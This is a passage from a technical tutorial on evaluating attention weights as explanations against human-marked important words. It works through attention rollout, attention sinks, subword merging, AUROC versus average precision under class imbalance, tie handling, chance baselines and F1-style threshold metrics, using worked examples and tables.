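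The equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). The share averaged 18.8% in BERT, where rollout's formula implies 48.6%, and 16.2% in the related model RoBERTa. If we recompute the example with 0.2W + 0.8I, "plot" gets 0.13 and "thin" gets 0.09, which reverses the order again. The measured share also varied from 1.3% to 61.3% between tokens in BERT, so no single split is right for every token.

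Some differences between recipes don't affect the ranking. *GMAR* (2025) writes rollout as a product of W + I, without the halves. Each factor is exactly twice Aₗ, so twelve layers multiply every score by 4,096. Leaving out the identity term is a substantive change, and would give "thin" 0.72 and "plot" 0.16 in the example.

Rollout can favour earlier tokens in a decoder, a model whose tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. If three tokens each spread their attention equally over the tokens they can see, rollout gives the first and second tokens equal scores in the third token's row after one layer. After two layers, the first has 0.32 and the second 0.24, because some of the first token's information also reaches the third through the second. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for how many tokens each position can see. *AtMan* (2023), which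 adapted rollout to decoders by appending the target text to the prompt, reported large artefacts at the last two image patches and suggested that the same restriction on attention might be the cause.

A rollout map also does not depend on the class it is supposed to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that in image models, rollout estimates each patch's contribution to the classification token regardless of which class the model predicts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information on, not of exactly how the model's internal vectors change.

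### Large weights that do little

Transformers often put much of their attention on tokens that carry almost no information. Su, Zhang and colleagues call these tokens attention sinks (*Attention Sink in Transformers*, 2026). The sinks are mostly the special markers in BERT, the first token in large language models, and background patches in image models.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured the share of heads in which the first token receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average, using sequences of 64 tokens. The share was 99% in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL. With random tokens as input, the shares were still 91% and 70%, so the weight has little to do with what the first token means.

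One cause of attention sinks is the softmax, whose weights must sum to 1 even when a head has no useful information to collect. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with unnormalised attention weights, sinks did not emerge. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they keep the model from mixing its tokens too much.

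As with BERT's separators, a large attention weight on a sink has little effect if the sink's value vector is short. A head outputs Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, the average of the value vectors vᵢ weighted by the attention weights aᵢ. The length of this output is at most Σᵢ aᵢ‖vᵢ‖, where ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of vᵢ. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this bound to show that a head attending mainly to tokens with short value vectors changes almost nothing. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens in LLaMA3-8B.

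The value-norm score of Kobayashi and colleagues multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it acts on, measured after the head transforms that vector. A separator with a weight of 0.60 and a vector length of 0.1 scores 0.06, while "superb", with a weight of 0.12 and a length of 1, scores 0.12. Including length also affects ordinary words, because rarer words had longer vectors in BERT. The rank correlation was 0.75 between rarity and length, but only 0.06 between rarity and weight. Common words such as "the" therefore tend to rank lower when the score includes length.

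The simplest treatment of a sink is to remove it and divide the remaining weights by their sum. Take a review of 200 words, 20 of them important, plus a separator that takes 0.60 of the attention. Let the important words hold 0.16 and the others 0.24, with an AUROC of 0.80 among the words alone:

| | AUROC | Attention mass on important words |
|---|---|---|
| Separator included as unimportant | 0.796 | 0.16 |
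| Separator removed, weights rescaled | 0.800 | 0.40 |

The separator outranks every important word, but it is only one of 181 unimportant elements, and rescaling cannot change the order within the review. The attention mass, by contrast, depends on the size of the separator's weight and rises by a factor of 2.5. AUROC also changes noticeably in very short inputs. For example, adding such a separator to the ten-word review, where the annotator marked "superb", "thin" and "slow", lowers AUROC from 0.90 to 0.79.

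### From subwords to words

Annotators usually mark words, but the model may split a word into several tokens. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), this happened to about 8% of words in newspaper text. The paper sums the attention to a word's tokens and averages the attention from them, so that the attention from each word still sums to 1.

Suppose the model splits "unwatchable" into three pieces with weights of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03, and leaves "slow" whole with a weight of 0.10. Summing the pieces' weights gives "unwatchable" a score of 0.18, which ranks it above "slow". Taking their mean gives 0.06 and taking their maximum gives 0.09, both of which rank it below "slow".

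Each rule has a bias even when the weights are pure noise. The sum favours words with many pieces, because a three-piece word's expected score is three times that of a one-piece word. The maximum also favours them, because the largest of three random draws exceeds a single draw three times out of four. The mean gives both kinds of word the same expected score, but averages vary less than single weights, so one-piece words take more of the top and bottom ranks. When only one piece of a word is informative, averaging it with the others also lowers the word's score.

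Summing attention over a word's pieces favours words that are split into more pieces. This bias can make attention look like a better predictor of importance than it is, because tokenisers mostly split rare words, and rare words are often the informative ones. Ranking words by their number of pieces alone shows how much of an evaluation score could come from this bias.

### The Attention Consistency study

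Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, made a different set of choices for language models. Their score, MACS, looks for input tokens that receive strong attention in layer after layer. At each generated token, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the latest token's row in every head and layer. Spread any weight on previously generated tokens equally over the input tokens.
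2. In each layer, keep the largest weight that any head places on each input token.
3. Multiply this by 0.8 and add 0.2, so that one layer with no attention does not wipe out the score.
4. Multiply the results over all layers, and express each product as a number of standard deviations from the mean.

In a three-layer model, a token with maxima of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.6³, or 0.22, before the final rescaling. A token with maxima of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gets 0.17, although the average of its maxima is higher. Unlike rollout, the score uses only direct links from the latest position, not paths through other input tokens.

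Lan and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.1-8B on 350 items from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, choosing items whose answer appears word for word in the text. The answer tokens served as the important elements, and the metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards a ranking with few errors near the top. They also masked up to 20% of the text and compared the damage from masking the highest-scoring tokens with the damage from masking the lowest-scoring ones. The masking column below uses the overlap between the new output and the original one, and a higher value is better:

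| Method | Area against answer tokens | Masking test |
|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |
| AttnLRP (passes relevance backwards from the output) | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| AtMan (suppresses attention to tokens and measures the effect) | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |

MACS clearly beats rollout, but its lead over AttnLRP is within the reported margins of about 0.03 on each score. That lead also depends on taking the maximum over heads. When Lan and colleagues used the average instead, the area fell to 0.570, and with the minimum it fell to 0.443.

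The areas are also inflated, because Lan and colleagues used the answer labels to pick the generation step with the highest area for each item. If a method scored 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability at each step, its average would be 0.40 for a single step but 0.49 for the best of five independent steps. AtMan has no such advantage, since it produces a single map for the whole output. For the masking test, Lan and colleagues ranked tokens by their average score over the steps, so the two numbers for MACS in the table describe different rankings.

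The results for rollout and AtMan differ between studies. The *AtMan* paper used a closely related metric, mean average precision, and reported 0.231 for rollout and 0.737 for AtMan on SQuAD. Lan and colleagues got 0.147 for rollout and 0.315 for AtMan. They attribute rollout's poor result to weak signals that accumulate in deep models, but the bias towards early tokens could also contribute. The studies used different versions of rollout and different set-ups, so we cannot tell which difference matters most.

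Using answer tokens as the reference tests whether a method finds the text that contains the answer. In one printed example, the question is what country Normandy is in, and the text describes Normandy as "a region in France". Only "France" counts as important, so a method loses precision if it ranks "Normandy" and "region" highly, even though those words show why France is the answer. The model may also be able to answer without the text, in which case a high weight on "France" need not have affected the output.

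Some evidence suggests that MACS picks up more than repeated words. In 97.68% of cases, its best step came before the model began to write the answer. Lan and colleagues plausibly take this as a sign that the model attends to the answer in advance. However, AtMan's area is twice that of rollout and its masking score is no higher, so a larger area does not guarantee a better result in the masking test.

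### Attention as one ingredient

Recent methods for language models often use attention together with other signals. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026) combine the influence of tokens on one another across layers with second derivatives of the output and the information lost when they mask a token. They report better agreement with human annotations than existing methods, but the second derivatives and the masking might account for most of the improvement, so this isn't evidence for attention weights on their own. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, describes FlowTracer, which treats attention as a flow network and gives more capacity to connections that can reach the chosen part of the output. It also accounts for influence that passes through previously generated tokens.

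Such comparisons still include plain attention, but they define it in several ways. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) lists last-layer attention, mean attention on the last token and rollout as three separate baselines for the same Llama model. It is right to separate them because results depend on the extraction method, and one method may have an AUROC of 0.60 where another has 0.80 on the same model. Anyone reporting an AUROC for attention should therefore state which row or generation step they used, which layers and heads they used and how they combined them, how they treated residual connections, vector lengths and special tokens, and how they joined subwords.

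## Measuring the ranking: AUROC and the precision-recall curve

With one score per element, an evaluator can measure how well the scores rank important elements above unimportant ones. Most studies report AUROC, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), or both. The example review, in which the annotator marked "superb", "thin" and "slow", is short enough to calculate both metrics by hand.

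### Building the ROC curve

Start with no words selected, then go down the list from the largest weight to the smallest and select one more word at each step. After each step, compute the recall and the false positive rate, which is the share of the seven unimportant words selected so far. The table also gives the precision, for use in the next metric:

| Last word selected | Important? | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
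|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | yes | 1/3 | 0/7 | 1/1 |
| acting | no | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| thin | yes | 2/3 | 1/7 | 2/3 |
| slow | yes | 3/3 | 1/7 | 3/4 |
| plot | no | 3/3 | 2/7 | 3/5 |
| the other five | no | 3/3 | 3/7 to 7/7 | 3/6 to 3/10 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. Each important word moves the curve up by 1/3, and each unimportant word moves it right by 1/7. The curve has a height of 1/3 over the first seventh of the horizontal axis and a height of 1 over the remaining six sevenths, so the area under it is 1/7 × 1/3 + 6/7 = 19/21, or 0.905.

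Counting pairs gives the same result. Three important and seven unimportant words form 21 pairs. "Superb" outranks all seven unimportant words, while "thin" and "slow" each outrank all of them except "acting", so 7 + 6 + 6 = 19 of the 21 pairs are in the right order. The two methods agree because each unimportant word adds a strip of width 1/7 to the area, whose height is the share of important words ranked above that word.

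An AUROC is easier to interpret when converted into a number of elements. Multiplying 1 − AUROC by the number of unimportant elements gives the average number of unimportant elements ranked above an important one. For the review, this is 2/21 × 7, or 0.67, because "superb" has no unimportant words above it and the other two important words have one each.

### Average precision

The precision-recall curve plots the precision in the table against the recall. The usual estimate of the area under it is average precision, the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the important words. The important words are at ranks 1, 3 and 4, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.806.

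This is lower than the AUROC of 0.905, although both describe the same ranking. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a formula that explains the gap. Both metrics count the unimportant elements ranked above each important one, but they divide this count by different numbers:

| Important word | Unimportant words above it | Divided by all unimportant words | Divided by all words selected so far |
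|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0/7 | 0/1 |
| thin | 1 | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| slow | 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 |
| 1 minus the mean | | AUROC = 0.905 | Average precision = 0.806 |

An unimportant word near the top of the list lowers average precision a lot, because few words have been selected at that point. AUROC divides by the same total wherever the error occurs.

Two programs can also report different values of AUPRC for the same ranking. If we connect the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines, the area is 0.764. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that this is incorrect because precision does not change linearly between two points. The paper's curved interpolation gives 0.769. The differences shrink when an input has many important elements, but anyone who reports AUPRC on short texts should state how they computed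 the area.

### Why the scale of the weights does not matter

AUROC and average precision don't change if we apply a strictly increasing function to all the scores of one input, because the function preserves their order and any ties. AUROC depends only on which element of each pair has the larger score, and on ties. Average precision depends only on how many elements, and how many important ones, score at least as high as each important element.

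Within one input, the softmax preserves the order of the logits, because it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by a total that is the same for every word. The logits and attention weights for that input therefore have the same AUROC and average precision. Because these metrics depend only on order, they are suitable for attention weights, whose size has no agreed meaning.

It also means they cannot detect a problem with the size of the weights. If we divide all the logits in the review by 100, every weight lies between 0.098 and 0.102. A heat map of these weights would look almost blank, but the AUROC is still 0.905 and the average precision is still 0.806. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise notes that rank-based measures of medical predictions are not strictly proper, meaning a model can get the best possible score without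 giving the right probabilities.

The proof requires a strictly increasing function, so it doesn't cover setting all weights below 0.05 to zero, which creates new ties, or taking absolute values of signed scores, which can change the order. Low-precision number formats can also turn very small weights into exact zeros, which is a reason to save the logits. The proof also covers only one input at a time. The softmax total differs between reviews, so switching from logits to weights can change a metric computed on a single ranked list of words from several reviews.

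### Ties and uniform attention

Ties matter because some models weight their elements almost equally, as Haab and colleagues found for bags of instances. AUROC counts each tied pair as half correct, so it is 0.5 if all ten words have a weight of 0.10.

For the precision-recall curve, the standard convention is to treat tied elements as one group. All ten words are then selected at once, with a precision equal to the prevalence of 0.30. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) uses this value as the baseline for scores that contain no ranking. But a careless calculation can give something very different for the same uniform weights:

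| Treatment of the ten tied words | Area or average precision |
|---|---|
| One group, selected together | 0.30 |
| Ranked in the order of the text | 0.27 |
| Ranked in reverse order of the text | 0.70 |
| Straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall | 0.65 |

The value is 0.70 because "slow" is the last word of the review and "thin" is the third from last. In a dataset whose important words tend to come near the end, a program that breaks ties by position could make uniform attention look like a good explanation. AUROC has the same weakness if the program ranks tied words by position instead of counting each tied pair as half. It would then be 0.24 in text order and 0.76 in reverse.

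The error from straight-line interpolation grows as important elements become rarer. At a prevalence of 0.01, a straight line gives uniform attention an area of 0.505, about fifty times the correct value of 0.01. The curved interpolation of Saito and Rehmsmeier gives the correct value. An evaluator can check any program by giving it constant scores, for which it should return an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC equal to the prevalence.

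Sparse attention also produces ties among the elements with zero weight. If the model puts all its weight on "superb", that word outranks all seven unimportant words, but "thin" and "slow" are tied with them. The AUROC is (7 + 3.5 + 3.5)/21, or 0.67, although the only word the model selected was important. Sparse attention can therefore have a low AUROC because its weights don't rank the zero-weight elements, even when the heaviest elements are important.

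### What to expect by chance

Scores with no relation to importance have an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence. For the precision-recall curve, Saito and Rehmsmeier give the prevalence as the chance level. This works well for long lists, but average precision on a short input is higher by chance. If an input has n elements, m of them important, and we rank them at random without ties, the expected average precision is

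(1/n) · [H + (n − H)(m − 1)/(n − 1)], where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

For the review, with n = 10 and m = 3, the expected average precision of a random ranking is 0.45, well above the prevalence of 0.30. It is higher because an important word that lands in first place by chance has a precision of 1, and unlucky placements cannot fully offset this. For 1,000 elements with 10 important ones, the expected value is 0.016, compared with a prevalence of 0.010.

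The observed 0.806 is therefore less impressive than it looks when compared with 0.30. Under the same formula, uniform attention has an average precision of 0.30 when ties are treated as one group, but adding tiny random numbers to the weights would raise the expected value to 0.45 without adding any information. A simple way to get the right baseline is to shuffle each input's scores many times and average the results.

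A high AUROC on one short input is weak evidence that attention weights predict importance. Four of the 120 possible sets of ranks give an AUROC of at least 0.905, so random scores would do at least as well as the example's attention weights on one review in thirty.

### Values below 0.5

Reversing a ranking swaps the correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs, so an AUROC of 0.2 becomes 0.8. An AUROC well below 0.5 over many inputs therefore means that the scores contain information about importance, but in the wrong direction.

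Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, report several such values. They trained a transformer on sentences from film reviews (SST) and compared its attention with rationales on those sentences, on full film reviews (Movies) and on 50 business reviews (Yelp-50). Their averages for models trained without rationales were:

| Score | SST | Movies | Yelp-50 |
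|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.356 | 0.700 | 0.519 |
| Attention rollout | 0.279 | 0.496 | 0.371 |

Reversing rollout's ranking would raise its AUROC on SST to 0.721. Last-layer attention scored 0.356 on SST, but reversing its ranking for that reason would lower its AUROC on Movies from 0.700 to 0.300. The better direction on SST is therefore the worse one on Movies, even though all three datasets involve sentiment. The reference rationales may explain part of the difference, because a heuristic produced those for SST while people marked those for Movies.

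An evaluator who gets an inverted result should first look for the cause. The evaluator may have swapped the labels or read the wrong row of the attention matrix, or the model may put large weights on punctuation and other tokens that annotators rarely mark. If none of these explains the result, the evaluator can use one set of inputs to decide whether high or low weights indicate importance, then test that choice on another set.

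An inverted ranking is harder to notice from average precision than from AUROC. Reversing the example ranking lowers its AUROC to 0.095, which is clearly unusual, but its average precision is still 0.231. With three important words among ten, average precision cannot fall below 0.216.

Training can also turn a low AUROC into a high one. When Ferreira and colleagues trained the model to match its last-layer attention to the rationales, the attention's AUROC on SST rose from 0.356 to 0.786. The AUROC of DecompX, a method that traces each token's contribution through the whole network to the final prediction, barely changed, from 0.585 to 0.584. They conclude that the model can satisfy the training objective in its last layer without relying more on the words in the rationales. The higher AUROC therefore shows only that the attention became more plausible, meaning that it agrees better with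 the rationales.

### When important elements are rare

A tissue slide may have thousands of patches, with only a few showing tumour. Suppose a slide has 1,000 patches and 10 are important, and attention ranks these 10 in places 11 to 20. Each important patch outranks 980 of the 990 unimportant ones, so the AUROC is 980/990, or 0.990. But none of the top 10 patches is important, so a pathologist who looks only at those will see no tumour.

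The average precision is (1/11 + 2/12 + … + 10/20)/10, or 0.331. This is about twenty times the value expected by chance, but low enough to show a problem near the top of the ranking. The shape of the precision-recall curve is more informative than the area under it. Precision rises from 0.09 at the first important patch to 0.50 at the last, whereas a good ranking starts with high precision. *Predicting and Validating Protein Interactions Using Network Structure* calls a rising curve a sign of "perverse retrieval", in which the negative cases tend to come first.

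Now compare this ranking, A, with a ranking B that puts five important patches in places 1 to 5 and the other five in places 496 to 500:

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.990 | 0.753 |
| Average precision | 0.331 | 0.508 |
| Important patches in the top 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Important patches in the top 20 | 10 | 5 |

A has the higher AUROC and B has the higher average precision. B is better for a pathologist who has time for ten patches and needs to see a clear example of tumour. A is better for one who will look at twenty and wants to find all the tumour. Neither metric accounts for how many patches the pathologist will look at, so reporting both is not enough to determine whether A or B is better for that pathologist.

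### The dispute over imbalance

Examples like this have led many researchers to conclude that AUROC is misleading when one class is much larger than the other, and that AUPRC should replace it. Saito and Rehmsmeier made an influential case for the precision-recall plot. They simulated two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8, but one was much better at placing positives near the top of the list. The precision-recall plot showed this difference, and the better one had a higher AUPRC.

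They also varied the number of negatives. At one cutoff, the weaker classifier found 500 of 1,000 positives. With 1,000 negatives, it also selected 160 of them, so about 75% of its selections were correct. With 10,000 negatives, it selected 1,600 of them, so only about 25% of its selections were correct. The ROC curve was the same in both cases.

A test on real data compared five programs that search a roundworm's genome for microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes. Only 111 of 13,555 candidates were positives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, at 0.886, but its AUPRC was 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of only 0.772 but the highest AUPRC, at 0.106.

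Researchers still argue that AUROC can be misleading when positives are rare. Ferreira and colleagues, citing earlier work, add average precision to their evaluation because AUROC "might be optimistic" when annotators mark only a small part of the text. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier to support preferring precision-recall measures to AUROC. The general guide *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls AUROC potentially "deceptive" under severe imbalance.

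Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that AUROC does not rise with imbalance at all. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with 1, 9 or 99 negatives for every positive. The distribution of AUROC stayed the same for each classifier, while AUPRC changed drastically. Copying the unimportant words of the example review, along with their scores, has the same effect:

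| Copies of each unimportant word | Prevalence | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.905 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.905 | 0.466 |

The table supports both sides. The constant AUROC shows that the scores separate important from unimportant words equally well in every row. But to find all three important words, a reader going down the list must read 4 words in the first row and 13 in the last. Only average precision reflects this extra reading.

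The table also shows why average precisions are hard to compare across datasets with different prevalences. Subtracting the prevalence gives 0.51 in the first row and 0.42 in the last, so the scores seem to get worse. Dividing by the prevalence gives 2.7 and 11, so they seem to get much better. Richardson and colleagues tested these two corrections and a third that rescales the range between chance and perfection, and none removed the effect of imbalance.

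McDermott and colleagues compare the metrics by how much each improves when a single mistake is corrected. A mistake is an important element ranked directly below an unimportant one, and swapping the two corrects it. On the slide with 1,000 patches, any such swap raises AUROC by 1/9,900, or about 0.0001. Moving the first important patch from second place to first raises average precision by 0.05, while moving the tenth from place 501 to 500 raises it by only 0.000004. Average precision therefore increases far more for corrections near the top of the ranking, and McDermott and colleagues argue that this difference, rather than imbalance, should determine the choice of metric.

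They state as a theorem that AUPRC always gains more from correcting the higher of two mistakes. For average precision on a finite list, this is usually true, but not always. Moving the k-th of m important elements up from rank r + 1 to rank r corrects a mistake and adds k/(m · r(r + 1)), so the gain depends on k as well as on the rank. If a list has five unimportant elements, then three important ones, one unimportant and one important, correcting the upper mistake adds 0.008 and correcting the lower one adds 0.011. Such exceptions don't change their main argument, because the rank usually matters much more than k.

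McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better under imbalance, and found it in 424. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most cited paper was Davis and Goadrich's, on the relationship between the two curves. Richardson and colleagues also trace the claim to a remark in that paper, which Davis and Goadrich did not test. The claim could still be correct, but the papers that repeat it are not independent evidence for it.

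AUPRC can also favour groups with a higher prevalence of positives. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with 5% and 1% positives and repeatedly changed the ranking to improve either AUROC or AUPRC. Optimising for AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while optimising for AUPRC favoured the group with 5% positives and, in one version of the simulation, made the ranking in the other group worse. Their tests on real data gave mixed results where the groups had similar prevalences and showed a clearer effect where the prevalences differed more. An evaluator who ranks words from many inputs together could see a similar bias towards inputs with more evidence.

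These papers disagree less than their titles suggest. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for information retrieval and other tasks where false positives near the top are harmful and fairness between groups is not a concern. Saito and Rehmsmeier's strongest example is a task of this kind. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* explains that AUPRC is lower than AUROC under imbalance because the two measure different things, and that AUROC does not overestimate performance. A post on the research blog Blopig accepts that AUPRC can be biased when used to optimise a model but still recommends reporting it alongside AUROC, which McDermott and colleagues do not object to.

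*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) studied methods for predicting missing connections in networks and found that the two metrics often disagreed about which methods were best when negatives outnumbered positives by ten to one. It recommends AUPRC or precision among the top P predictions, where P is presumably the number of positives. This recommendation makes sense if users will act only on the top predictions, though the disagreement alone does not show which metric was right.

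For attention weights, the choice between AUROC and average precision depends on the claim being tested. AUROC fits the claim that important words generally receive more weight than unimportant ones, and it is the safer metric for comparing datasets with different prevalences. Average precision fits the claim that the darkest parts of a heat map are important. People usually look at those parts first, so average precision is often a good choice for heat maps, even when the classes are balanced.

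Richardson and colleagues suggest judging the top of the list with the partial AUROC, which uses only the part of the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate. They use a limit of 0.1 and rescale the area so that a random ranking still scores 0.5. But on a slide with 990 unimportant patches, this limit allows 99 false positives, and ranking A still scores 0.947 while ranking B scores only 0.737. With a limit of 0.01, A falls to about 0.50 and B scores 0.75. The partial AUROC shows the problem with A only if the limit matches the small number of patches that someone will look at.

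### How close to perfect is close enough?

Raising the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the number of wrongly ordered pairs by a factor of five. This can matter a great deal to a model that discards elements with low attention, as Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019) showed in an early study of graph networks, *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*. They trained such models on graphs whose important nodes they knew. In the simplest task, each node has a colour and the model has to count the green ones. It gives each node an attention weight and drops the nodes with low weights before making its prediction.

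They used AUROC to compare the weights with the known important nodes. They note that some other measures can give scores that are too high when attention concentrates on one node or spreads evenly over all of them. They also used the ROC curve to help choose a cutoff, because each point shows how many important nodes a cutoff would lose and how many unimportant ones it would keep.

In 100 training runs with different starting values, counting accuracy rose steeply as the AUROC approached 1. It was close to 100% only when attention was nearly perfect, and it dropped significantly even at an AUROC of 0.99. Knyazev and colleagues describe the relationship as exponential.

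This is less surprising when AUROC is converted into a number of misranked nodes. In a graph with 10 green nodes and 90 others, an AUROC of 0.99 means that an average of 0.9 other nodes rank above each green one. At 0.95, the average is 4.5. Wrongly keeping or dropping even one node can change the count. A sentiment classifier that finds three negative words in a review can often miss one and still be right, so we should not expect its accuracy to fall as quickly.

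A second task, counting triangles in a graph, only partly confirmed the finding. The best trained attention had an AUROC of about 0.97, which Knyazev and colleagues thought was too low to produce the jump in accuracy. One model with an AUROC of 0.96 was right on 48% of the large test graphs, while the same type of network trained with the true attention weights reached 99.4%. Knyazev and colleagues inferred that accuracy would also jump in this task once attention was accurate enough, but they did not observe the values in between.

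Their results also include two models with almost the same AUROC but very different accuracies. Both were versions of one network, trained on the colour task with the correct attention weights as a training signal. One version kept all nodes above a fixed weight, and the other kept a fixed share of the nodes. On large graphs with colours that had not appeared in training, the first was right 89% of the time and the second 28%. The AUROCs over all test graphs were 0.998 and 0.999, respectively. The share of green nodes varies from graph to graph, so keeping a fixed share can drop green nodes or retain others even when every green node ranks first.

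## Cutting the scores into a selection: F1, overlap and top-k

Explanations often depend on a rule for cutting a ranking, as the accuracy of Knyazev and colleagues' network did. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) point out in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that users usually see importance scores as a set of highlighted words. They can't tell which word ranked just below the cutoff.

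A threshold-based metric scores that set. It is the right choice when people or programs will use the selection itself. Kamp and colleagues, for example, mention a study in which fraud analysts saw the six most important features of each case. A ranking metric fits better if readers will see a heat map with continuous shading, because a cut would add a decision unrelated to what they see.

The number of highlighted words can be based on how people read. Sun shows the five highest-scoring highlights because users often focus on a few causes of an event rather than the complete cause. Sun also repeated part of the experiments with three and nine highlights and found consistent results. Many comparisons would not pass this check, though it takes little work to run.

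### F1 and intersection over union

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × (important words selected) / (words selected + important words).

Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, divides the number of important words selected by the number of words that are selected, important or both. Both metrics run from 0 to 1. In the example review, the annotator marked "superb", "thin" and "slow", and four ways of cutting the attention weights give these results:

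| Cut | Words selected | F1 | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of at least 0.50 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of at least 0.15 | superb, acting | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Three largest weights | superb, acting, thin | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| Weight of at least 0.10 | superb, acting, thin, slow | 0.857 | 0.75 |

Every row uses the same weights, with an AUROC of 0.905, so an F1 reported without its cutting rule is almost impossible to interpret.

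Intersection over union equals F1/(2 − F1), so both metrics rank any two selections the same way on a single input, but their averages over several inputs can rank two methods differently. Suppose method A has an F1 of 1 on one review and 0 on another, while method B has 0.60 on both. B has the higher average F1, 0.60 against 0.50, but A has the higher average intersection over union, 0.50 against 0.43.

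Neither metric counts the unimportant words that a method correctly leaves out. If the review had 90 more words, none of which the annotator marked or the method selected, F1 would stay the same. If those words also ranked last, AUROC would rise from 0.905 to 0.993. F1 is therefore useful for long documents, where almost any method can leave out hundreds of obviously irrelevant words.

Precision at k is the share of important words among the k highest-scoring ones. For the review, it is 0.67 at k = 3, and the precision column in the table for the ROC curve lists the other values. It suits a reader who will look at exactly k words and doesn't care how many other important words exist. When k equals the number of important words, precision, recall and F1 are equal.

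### Matching whole phrases

Annotators often mark phrases, but a method can get a good F1 by selecting scattered single words. For methods that select text, DeYoung and colleagues therefore report a second score in ERASER. A selected span matches a marked span if their intersection over union exceeds 0.5, and precision, recall and F1 are computed from the number of matches. They chose this over exact matching because one extra word would prevent an exact match but usually wouldn't change the meaning. They call the result "IOU F1", but we will call it span F1 to avoid confusion with intersection over union computed over all the words of an input.

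Suppose an annotator of the review marked two phrases, "acting is superb" and "thin and slow". The four words with the largest weights lie inside these phrases, so their precision is 1, their recall is 4/6 and their token F1 is 0.80. But no two of them are adjacent, so each counts as a separate one-word span. Each span covers only a third of a marked phrase, which is too little to count as a match, so the span F1 is 0. Adding "is" and "and" to the selection would raise both scores to 1.

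The gap can be almost as large on real data. On ERASER's film reviews, a model that can select any words and was trained without rationales had a token F1 of 0.322 and a span F1 of 0.012. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose rationales are whole sentences, a model that can select only whole sentences had a token F1 of 0.812 and a span F1 of 0.835.

Attention weights have the same problem with phrases. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, compared the attention of a recurrent network with human rationales for film reviews. They also tried a training method that keeps the model's predictions stable when its attention scores change slightly:

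| Metric | Ordinary training | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.563 | 0.651 |
| AUPRC | 0.326 | 0.417 |
| Token F1 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Span F1 | 0.011 | 0.033 |

All four metrics improved, but by very different amounts. Span F1 tripled but stayed close to zero. Kitada and Iyatomi do not say how they cut the weights when they describe the metrics, so we cannot tell how much of the low F1 comes from the ranking and how much from the cut.

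### Sharper weights, same ranking

Cutting at a fixed value brings back something that ranking metrics ignore, the size of the weights. Squaring all the weights in the review and dividing by their new total has the same effect as doubling the logits, the earlier example of a change that preserves the order. The four largest weights become 0.52, 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The F1 changes under some rules and not under others:

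| Rule | F1, original weights | F1, squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| At least 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| At least 0.10 | 0.857 | 0.667 |
| Above the mean weight | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| More than one standard deviation above the mean | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Three largest | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Best possible cut | 0.857 | 0.857 |

The second model would appear to have worse attention than the first with a cut at 0.10, but better attention with a cut at 0.50. Both comparisons would be measuring how concentrated the weights are. It helps to check whether two methods select about the same number of words before treating a difference in F1 as a difference in quality.

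### Ways to set the cut

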